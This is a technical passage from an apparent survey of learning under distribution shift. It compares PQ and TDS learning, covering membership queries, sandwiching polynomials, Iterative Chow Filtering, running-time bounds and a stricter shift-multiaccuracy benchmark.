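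To see why the restriction matters, suppose the data are uniform in the unit ball and the true halfspace contains the whole ball, so every answer is +1. The learner can be certain of a label only inside the convex hull of the points it has queried (the smallest convex set containing them), because for any point outside the hull, some halfspace fits all the answers but labels that point −1.

If all N queried points lie in the unit ball, N smaller balls cover their convex hull, each with the segment from the centre to one queried point as its diameter. These balls have radius at most 1/2, so the hull fills at most a fraction N/2^d of the unit ball. Labelling 95 per cent of the ball therefore takes almost a million queries for d = 20 and about 10³⁰ for d = 100.

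If the learner can query points outside the ball, 2d queries can be enough. It queries the points at distance √d from the origin in both directions along each coordinate axis. If all the answers are +1, every point in the ball must also be labeled +1, because the convex hull of the queried points contains the ball. For d = 100, this takes 200 queries at distance 10. The algorithm of Klivans and colleagues can also query distant points, since a query (x, c) with a small c becomes a query at x/c.

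### Why queries do not help testable agnostic learning

Queries are much less useful in the older model of testable agnostic learning, which involves no distribution shift. Lange and Qiao (2025), in *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning*, prove that wherever agnostic learning from random examples is hard, testable learning is hard even with queries. Their examples are decision trees and juntas (functions that depend on only a few coordinates), both of which are believed to be hard to learn agnostically from random examples. Queries can, however, help agnostic learners that are allowed to assume a particular data distribution.

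The connection between learning and refutation described earlier suggests why. A tester-learner that checks whether data are uniform on {0, 1}^d has to distinguish two situations. In the first, the data are uniform and every label is a coin toss. In the second, the data come from a sparse random subset of {0, 1}^d, where labels correlate with some function in the class, and labels outside the subset are coin tosses. The learner can find points of the subset only in its sample, so queries about new points return coin tosses in both situations.

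In the first situation, the tester-learner must accept, and no classifier can do better than chance. In the second, it must either reject or return a classifier that beats chance, so it distinguishes random labels from correlated ones. Its queries gave it no information, because the answers were coin tosses it could have made itself. It therefore yields a refuter that uses only random examples, and refuters yield agnostic learners.

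The query algorithm for halfspaces works because a single halfspace labels the whole space, so labels queried far from the data still determine the labels near it. The agnostic setting does not assume such a halfspace. The contrast between the two results is therefore due to noise-free labels as much as to distribution shift, and Theorem 12 does not cover agnostic TDS learning.

Lange and Qiao also show a limit of algorithms that use queries only to sample labelled points from chosen distributions. Such algorithms can solve some problems under the uniform distribution, but also testing for that distribution requires using queries differently. The halfspace algorithm is one of these algorithms, since it queries only random Gaussian points and averages the answers.

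Klivans and colleagues describe the contrast as a clear separation between testable learning and TDS learning, but it does not separate TDS learning from PQ learning. Their algorithm is a PQ learner, and the usual conversion turns it into a TDS learner that uses the same queries.

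## Other classes under a known training distribution: whether whole-set rejection is easier

For realizable halfspaces with Gaussian training data, the best known running times for PQ and TDS learning have the same form. No general theorem guarantees this for other classes. A PQ learner for a fixed training distribution always yields a TDS learner, so rejecting whole test sets is never much harder than rejecting single points. It could be easier, because TDSBoost, the conversion in the other direction, needs a TDS learner that works for every training distribution.

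### Why TDSBoost fails for a fixed training distribution

TDSBoost divides the domain into regions and runs the TDS learner on the training and test points from each one. Suppose the learner works only for standard Gaussian training data. It receives such data at the first node, and if it often rejects, Algorithm 1 finds a valid weak test. But this test may send all points with x₁ > 0 to the right and the rest to the left. The first coordinate of the training points at the right-hand node then has mean 0.80 and variance 0.36 instead of 0 and 1. This happens even if the test barely separates P from Q, because it still splits the points into two groups of similar size.

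Neither of the learner's guarantees covers such data. The learner may reject even when P and Q are identical within the region, for instance because it compares the test moments with those of a Gaussian. TDSBoost would then search for a weak test that does not exist. The learner may also accept and return an inaccurate classifier.

Restricting only the test points to the region does not help because, although the learner would receive Gaussian training data at every node, the restriction creates a shift. The learner could then reject even if P and Q were equal, and its rejections would give no information about how P and Q differ within the region.

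In Remark 9 of the equivalence paper, Klivans and colleagues note that the conversion still works if the learner only needs each training point to have some property, such as lying within a given ball or at least a given distance from the true boundary. Removing points cannot destroy such a property. It can make a Gaussian distribution non-Gaussian, because being Gaussian is a property of the whole distribution. Log-concavity, a weaker condition that requires the logarithm of the density to be concave, survives restriction to a convex region, but the regions in TDSBoost can have any shape because they depend on the outputs of an arbitrary learner.

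Without a general conversion, theorists have to compare the two models class by class. Most known algorithms for both rely on the same tool.

### Sandwiching polynomials

For this argument it helps to write the two labels as 0 and 1. A function f has sandwiching degree ℓ if there are polynomials p_down and p_up of degree at most ℓ with

p_down(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x) for every x,

and if the gap p_up − p_down is at most ε on average under the training distribution. The sandwiching degree of a class is the smallest ℓ that works for all its functions.

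Conjunctions under the uniform distribution on {0, 1}^d are an example. Let f be 1 if 50 particular bits are all 1. The constant 0 is a lower polynomial, and the product of the first seven of these bits is an upper polynomial, because it equals 1 whenever f does. The product is 1 for one string in 128, so the average gap is below 0.008. So degree 7 is enough for ε = 0.01, however long the conjunction is. Without assumptions on the training data, PQ and TDS learning of conjunctions would yield a learner for DNF formulas, but under the uniform distribution both are feasible.

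Ordinary PAC learning needs only one polynomial that is close to f on average over the training distribution. This is not enough under distribution shift, because all the test points could lie where the polynomial is far from f. The two inequalities hold at every point, including every test point. A learner can therefore draw conclusions about f by checking the averages of low-degree polynomials on the test sample, even though it knows neither f nor the two polynomials.

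The running time is usually about d^ℓ, because a polynomial of degree ℓ in d variables has up to about that many terms. A polynomial of degree 7 in 100 bits can have about 17 billion terms.

Some algorithms need the average of the squared gap to be small, which is a stronger requirement. Suppose the gap is 100 at one training point in 10,000 and 0 elsewhere. The average gap is then 0.01, but the average squared gap is 1.

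The algorithms also assume that, under the training distribution, low-degree polynomials rarely take values far above their average. Gaussians, other log-concave distributions and the uniform distribution on bit strings have this property.

### How a whole-set learner checks averages

The first TDS learners of this kind required a small squared gap. *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2024), by Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, showed that a small average gap suffices. Their learner first fits a classifier h to the training data. Then, for every low-degree product of coordinates χ(x), it compares the training and test averages of χ(x) and of h(x)χ(x). The averages of h(x)χ(x) are called the Chow parameters of h. The learner rejects the test set if any average differs too much.

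To see why this works, note that h mislabels x if h(x) = 1 and f(x) = 0, or the reverse. The test error is therefore the average over Q of

h(1 − f) + (1 − h)f ≤ h(1 − p_down) + (1 − h)p_up.

The right-hand side contains only low-degree products, some of them multiplied by h. If the average of each product over Q matches its average over P, the average of the whole right-hand side over Q is close to its average over P. The average over P is at most P(h ≠ f) + ε, because replacing f by the polynomials adds at most the gap at each point. The test error is therefore only slightly above the training error.

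The averages must match more closely when the sandwiching polynomials have larger coefficients, because large coefficients magnify small differences. The running time of this learner therefore grows with the size of the coefficients.

### Why a selector cannot make the averages match

A PQ learner cannot always make the test averages match the training averages by removing test points. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* gives a simple example. Let P be uniform on [−1, 1], let Q be uniform on [0, 1], and let h be 1 from 0 upwards and 0 below. The average of h is 1/2 on the training distribution. On the test distribution it is 1, and removing points cannot change it because h is 1 on every test point.

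If the selector may reject at most 2 per cent of P, it can reject at most 4 per cent of Q, because Q is twice as dense as P on [0, 1]. The accepted test points therefore contribute at least 0.96 to the average of h, far above 1/2. A TDS learner can reject this test set, but a PQ learner has to label almost all of it.

Labelling a test set from Q is safe if h is accurate enough on P. Q is never more than twice as dense as P, so the average of any non-negative quantity, including the error of h, is at most twice as large on Q as on P. A selector therefore only has to ensure that the relevant averages on accepted test points are at most R times those on the training distribution, for some factor R. Two algorithms ensure this, one for squares of polynomials and one for polynomials combined with the classifier.

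### Spectral filtering

The first of these is the outlier search of Goel and colleagues, which the PQ learner for general halfspaces also uses. The search is called spectral filtering because finding the low-degree polynomial whose average square grows most from the training to the test distribution is an eigenvalue problem, which computers can solve quickly.

In the earlier Gaussian example with 0.1 per cent of the test points at distance 100, the average square of p(x) = x₁² rises from 3 to about 100,000. If the filter allows this average to grow by a factor of 8,000, as in the earlier calculation for halfspaces, the average over accepted points may be at most 24,000. The filter must therefore reject at least three quarters of the distant points.

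After filtering, the PQ learner can label the accepted test points using a polynomial p̂ fitted to the training labels by least squares. The difference p̂ − p_down is a low-degree polynomial whose average square is small on P, so its average square is also small on the accepted test points, up to the filter's factor. The same applies to p_up − p_down, which is at least as large as f − p_down. On the accepted test points, p̂ is therefore close to p_down, which is close to f, so rounding p̂ to 0 or 1 gives few wrong labels.

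The filter controls only squares, so both steps use them, and the class must have a small squared gap. For several important classes, this requirement makes the known degree bounds much worse.

### Iterative Chow Filtering, step by step

Iterative Chow Filtering, published in May 2026, needs only a small average gap. It takes the classifier h into account, as the whole-set test does. The PQ learner first fits h to the training data by polynomial regression, minimising the average absolute error. It then builds the selector as follows, with R set to about 1/η, where η is the permitted rejection rate.

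1. Consider the points that h labels 1 and the points that it labels 0 separately. For each group, consider all polynomials p of degree at most ℓ for which the sum of |p| over the group's training points, divided by the size of the whole training sample, is at most about ε/R. Their average square must also stay below a fixed limit.
2. Reject every test point where one of these polynomials is extremely large for the group that contains the point.
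3. Find the group and polynomial with the largest sum over the group's remaining test points, divided by the size of the original test sample. If this value is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise find a threshold τ such that the points in the group with |p(x)| > τ make up at least R times as large a share of the test sample as of the training sample, plus a tiny amount Δ. Reject all of these points and return to step 3.

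A threshold as in step 4 always exists. The average of |p| is the integral over τ of the share of points where |p| exceeds τ. If the test share were less than R times the training share, plus Δ, for every τ, then the test average would be less than R times the training average, plus a small term from Δ. The constants make this total exactly ε, so the algorithm would have stopped in step 3.

For example, let P be a standard Gaussian on the line, let h(x) be 1 for x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, and let R = 10. Suppose 95 per cent of the test points come from P and 5 per cent lie at x = 6. The points that h labels 1 contribute 1.5 to the training average of x⁴ and about 66 to the test average, or 44 times as much. If the search returns a multiple of x⁴, the lowest valid threshold, ignoring Δ, is at x = 2.54. The selector rejects all points above it, about 0.55 per cent of P and 5.5 per cent of Q. It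 does not reject points below −2.54, because h labels them 0, which puts them in the other group.

The rejection rate stays low because every round removes at least R times as much of the test sample as of the training sample. Together the rounds can remove at most the whole test sample, so they remove at most about 1/R = η of the training distribution, and Step 2 adds very little to this.

The bound on the error follows the same inequality as for the whole-set learner. When the algorithm stops, the two terms h(1 − p_down) and (1 − h)p_up are at most about R times as large on accepted test points as on the training distribution. If γ is the average gap between the sandwiching polynomials, then for realizable data

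Q(h ≠ f and g = 1) ≤ R · (P(h ≠ f) + γ) + a small term.

No squares appear because h separates the points where false positives are possible from those where false negatives are possible. The result also holds without a limit on the coefficients of the sandwiching polynomials.

Each round rejects at least a fraction Δ of the test sample, so there are at most 1/Δ rounds. Finding the polynomial in step 3 is a convex optimisation problem, and the total time is polynomial in d^ℓ. The constants are again impractical. In ten dimensions, with degree 2 and ε = η = 0.1, the proven upper bound on the number of rounds is above 100 trillion.

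### Using the filter for a verdict on the whole set

Chow filtering also gives a better TDS learner than the general conversion from PQ to TDS learning does. The learner runs the filter with R close to 2 or lower, instead of 1/η, and counts how many fresh test points the selector rejects. If the selector rejects few, the learner accepts and outputs h.

Such a small R would normally allow the selector to reject half of P or more. But the filter rejects at most 1/R times as much of P as of Q, and by the definition of total variation distance, Q(g = 0) ≤ P(g = 0) + TV(P, Q). Combining the two bounds gives, up to small terms,

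P(g = 0) ≤ TV(P, Q)/(R − 1).

With R = 2, the selector therefore rejects little of the training distribution if the shift is small. The learner can be made to accept every test distribution within distance θ of P, with an error of at most

λ_test + R(λ_train + opt) + Rθ/(R − 1) + ε.

Here λ_train and λ_test are the training and test errors of the function that achieves λ, and opt is the lowest training error in the class. Suppose λ_train, opt and θ are all 1 per cent and λ_test is 0. With R = 2, the bound is 6 per cent, ignoring ε. The general conversion gives about 29 per cent even with the best choice of η.

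If the learner does not have to tolerate any shift, R can be close to 1 and the bound falls to λ + opt + ε. For λ = 1 per cent, as in the earlier comparison, the bound is 1.5 per cent, against 20.5 per cent from the conversion and 32 per cent from the older moment test. TDS learning therefore has an advantage in accuracy when labels are noisy, since no PQ learner can avoid an error of order λ/η at rejection rate η.

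### Why per-point rejection needs accuracy εη

Even without noise, known PQ algorithms must be more accurate on the training distribution to reject fewer test points. The filter allows averages on accepted test points to be 1/η times as large as on the training distribution. To keep the test error below ε, both the training error of h and the average gap between the sandwiching polynomials must therefore be of order εη. A TDS learner accepts the test set only if the averages nearly match, so it needs an accuracy of order ε. For ε = η = 0.1, the PQ algorithms need an accuracy of order 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the TDS learner.

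Some of this overhead is unavoidable. Let η = 0.1, and let Q be P restricted to a region that contains 20 per cent of P. The selector can reject at most half of the region. On the rest, the classifier may mislabel at most a fraction ε of Q, which is only 0.2ε, or 2ηε, of P. A TDS learner may avoid this problem by rejecting the test set. The product of η and ε also appears in Rejectron, where the rejection bound times the error bound is about v/n.

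TDSBoost needs only a learner with accuracy of order ε, because it trains a new classifier in every region. Retraining is less effective when the training distribution P is fixed, because the sandwiching polynomials are close together only on average over all of P. In a region with 20 per cent of P's probability mass, their average gap may be five times as large. To guarantee the same accuracy there, the learner needs polynomials with a smaller average gap over P, and these usually have a higher degree.

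### Running times for both models

The table gives the exponent ℓ in the running time d^ℓ for noisy labels, omitting constants and most logarithmic factors. The PQ column assumes η = ε. The bounds for halfspaces, intersections and decision trees come from Goel and colleagues, and the others follow from *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*. "Uniform" means uniform over strings of d bits. A polynomial threshold function labels points by the sign of a polynomial, so a halfspace is the degree-1 case.

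| Class | Training distribution | TDS exponent | PQ exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁴ |
| Intersections of k halfspaces | Gaussian or uniform | k⁶/ε² | k⁶/ε⁴ |
| Decision trees of size s | Uniform | log(s/ε) | log(s/ε) |
| DNF formulas of size s, for constant ε | Uniform | (log s)² | (log s)² |
| Circuits of size s and depth t | Uniform | (log s)^O(t) · log(1/ε) | (log s)^O(t) · log(1/ε) |
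| Polynomial threshold functions of degree 2 | Gaussian | 1/ε⁸ | 1/ε¹⁶ |
| Polynomial threshold functions of degree 2 | Uniform | 1/ε⁹ | 1/ε¹⁸ |
| Polynomial threshold functions of degree 3 | Gaussian | 1/ε^4,116 | 1/ε^8,232 |

Where the exponent depends only on the logarithm of 1/ε, the extra accuracy multiplies the exponent by a constant factor, since log(1/ε²) is twice log(1/ε). Where it depends on a power of 1/ε, the power doubles. For halfspaces with ε = 0.1, the exponent rises from about 100 to about 10,000. All these algorithms run in time polynomial in d for fixed ε, k, s and t, but those in both columns of the Gaussian rows are too slow to run in practice at ε = 0.1.

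The table compares upper bounds, so it does not prove that TDS learning is easier for any of these classes. Better PQ algorithms may exist, and it is unknown whether efficient PQ learning requires sandwiching polynomials.

Chow filtering gives the first PQ learner for arbitrary functions of a constant number of halfspaces under any log-concave training distribution with mean 0 and equal variance in all directions. Its running time is polynomial in d for fixed ε, but the exponent grows exponentially in a power of 1/ε. The older whole-set test does not give a comparable bound, because its running time grows with the coefficients of the sandwiching polynomials, and the known polynomials for this class may have very large coefficients.

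### How the leading candidate for a separation fell

In the discussion section of their equivalence paper, Klivans and colleagues name one class, constant-depth circuits, for which TDS learning seemed easier than PQ learning under a fixed training distribution. These circuits combine bits using AND, OR and NOT gates in a fixed number of layers, and each gate may have any number of inputs. A DNF formula is a circuit with two layers. Under the uniform distribution, constant-depth circuits had an efficient TDS learner but no efficient PQ learner.

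Braverman proved in 2008 that constant-depth circuits have sandwiching polynomials with a small average gap and a degree that grows as a power of the logarithm of the circuit's size. For a small squared gap, the best known degree is a power of the size itself. TDS learners could use Braverman's result from 2024 onwards, but spectral filtering could not, because it required a small squared gap.

For DNF formulas with s terms, spectral filtering gave a PQ learner whose running time is d raised to a power of about √s. When s = d², this is about d^d, which exceeds the number of possible inputs, 2^d. Chow filtering reduces the exponent to order (log s)², so the running time for s = d² becomes d^O(log² d). This quasipolynomial bound grows faster than any polynomial in d but far slower than an exponential.

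*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* appeared in the same month as the equivalence paper, and the two share three authors (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan). For constant-depth circuits, the PQ learner's running time now has the same form as the TDS learner's and essentially matches that of Linial, Mansour and Nisan's classic algorithm for PAC learning without shift. The apparent advantage of TDS learning therefore came from how earlier PQ algorithms worked.

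Chow filtering also removed a gap for polynomial threshold functions. For degree-2 functions under the uniform distribution, the best earlier PQ algorithm took time exponential in d, even for constant ε.

According to the Chow filtering paper, several TDS results for special classes still have no PQ version, or even a TDS version that tolerates a small shift. One probable example is noise-free intersections of halfspaces, for which *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* gives faster TDS learners than the general method. Goel and colleagues expected that their filtering could bring similar improvements to TDS learners that tolerate shift, but did not work this out. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) studies TDS learning of neural networks, and none of the 2026 papers on the two models mentions a PQ counterpart.

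As of May 2026, nobody had proved a separation for any class and training distribution. Such a proof would need a lower bound that applies to PQ learners but not to TDS learners. The known lower bounds for a fixed training distribution, such as those for monotone functions and general halfspaces, cannot show a separation because they apply to TDS learning and extend to PQ learning only through the easy conversion.

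### A stricter benchmark for noisy labels

The usual definition of agnostic TDS learning also makes the model look easier than it might be, because it allows a test error of λ + opt + ε. Suppose there is no shift and the best function errs on 10 per cent of points. Then opt is 10 per cent and λ is 20 per cent, since λ adds the training and test errors, so the learner may err on 30 per cent of points plus ε. An ordinary agnostic learner has to achieve 10 per cent plus ε.

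This matters for lower bounds, as Stavropoulos explains. For halfspaces under a Gaussian, agnostic learning to error opt + ε takes time d^Ω(1/ε²) in the statistical query model. But learning to error C · opt + ε takes only polynomial time for any constant C > 1, even 1.01. The hardness of agnostic learning therefore does not imply a lower bound for a TDS learner that may err three times as often as the best function.

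Stavropoulos proposes a stronger condition, which he calls shift multiaccuracy. If the learner accepts, its classifier h must satisfy

Q(h ≠ f) ≤ P(y ≠ f) + ε for every f in C,

where y is the training label. On the test points, h may disagree with each function in the class only about as often as that function errs on the training data. The condition involves no test labels. It implies a test error of at most λ + ε. To see this, let f be the function that achieves λ. The test error of h is at most the test error of f plus the share of test points on which h and f disagree, and this share is at most the training error of f plus ε.

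A small example shows how the condition improves on minimizing training error. Suppose the inputs do not shift, and the class contains two functions that disagree on 20 per cent of points. The training labels are random on these points, and both functions are right on all others, so each has a training error of 10 per cent. If the learner outputs the first function and the test labels match the second, the test error is 20 per cent, which equals λ + opt. A classifier that tosses a coin on the disputed points disagrees with each function on only 10 per cent of points. It satisfies the condition, and its test error is 10 per cent, which equals λ.

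As in this example, the classifier may have to be randomized. An algorithm from fairness research finds such classifiers by calling an agnostic learner repeatedly. Stavropoulos combines this algorithm with the Chow-parameter test above, so the known running times for whole-set rejection also hold under the stronger condition.

The new definition inherits the hardness of agnostic learning. Without shift, a classifier that meets the condition with parameter ε can be converted into an agnostic learner with excess error of order √ε. Substituting √ε for ε in the agnostic lower bound d^Ω(1/ε²) gives a lower bound of d^Ω(1/ε) for TDS learning of halfspaces under a Gaussian. The best previous lower bound was about d^Ω(log 1/ε), and the best algorithm takes about d^(1/ε²) time. Ignoring constants, the exponent at ε = 0.01 is between 100 and 10,000, whereas the old lower bound on it was about 5. For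 intersections of k halfspaces, the lower bound is about d^Ω(log k + 1/ε). All these lower bounds apply to statistical query algorithms and require that ε does not shrink too quickly as d grows.

Stavropoulos also determines, up to polynomial factors, how many examples the stronger form of TDS learning needs. The number depends on the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well its functions can fit m random labels on average. If the complexity is at most ε for samples of size m, then m examples are enough, up to factors polynomial in 1/ε. If it is larger than a constant times ε, every learner needs at least on the order of √m examples, even with noiseless training labels. For halfspaces in d dimensions, the complexity is at most of order √(d/m), so a number of examples polynomial in d and 1/ε is enough.

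The proof connects TDS learning to a simpler task, testing whether any function in the class has a noticeably different average on P and Q. Combining such a tester with an agnostic learner gives a TDS learner, and a TDS learner can be converted into such a tester. For some classes, agnostic learning alone can need far less data than TDS learning, because the learner does not have to detect a shift.

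Stavropoulos formulates the benchmark for TDS learning, and a PQ counterpart does not seem to exist yet. A natural version would limit disagreement on accepted points only:

Q(h ≠ f and g = 1) ≤ P(y ≠ f)/η + ε for every f in C.

The factor 1/η is necessary because PQ learning has a lower bound of order λ/η. The proof for Chow filtering suggests that this condition is achievable. It bounds the disagreement between h and f on accepted test points by 1/η times their disagreement on the training distribution, and a multiaccurate h would limit the training disagreement to about P(y ≠ f). If the argument extends to random classifiers, it would remove the term opt/η from the current error bound for PQ learning.
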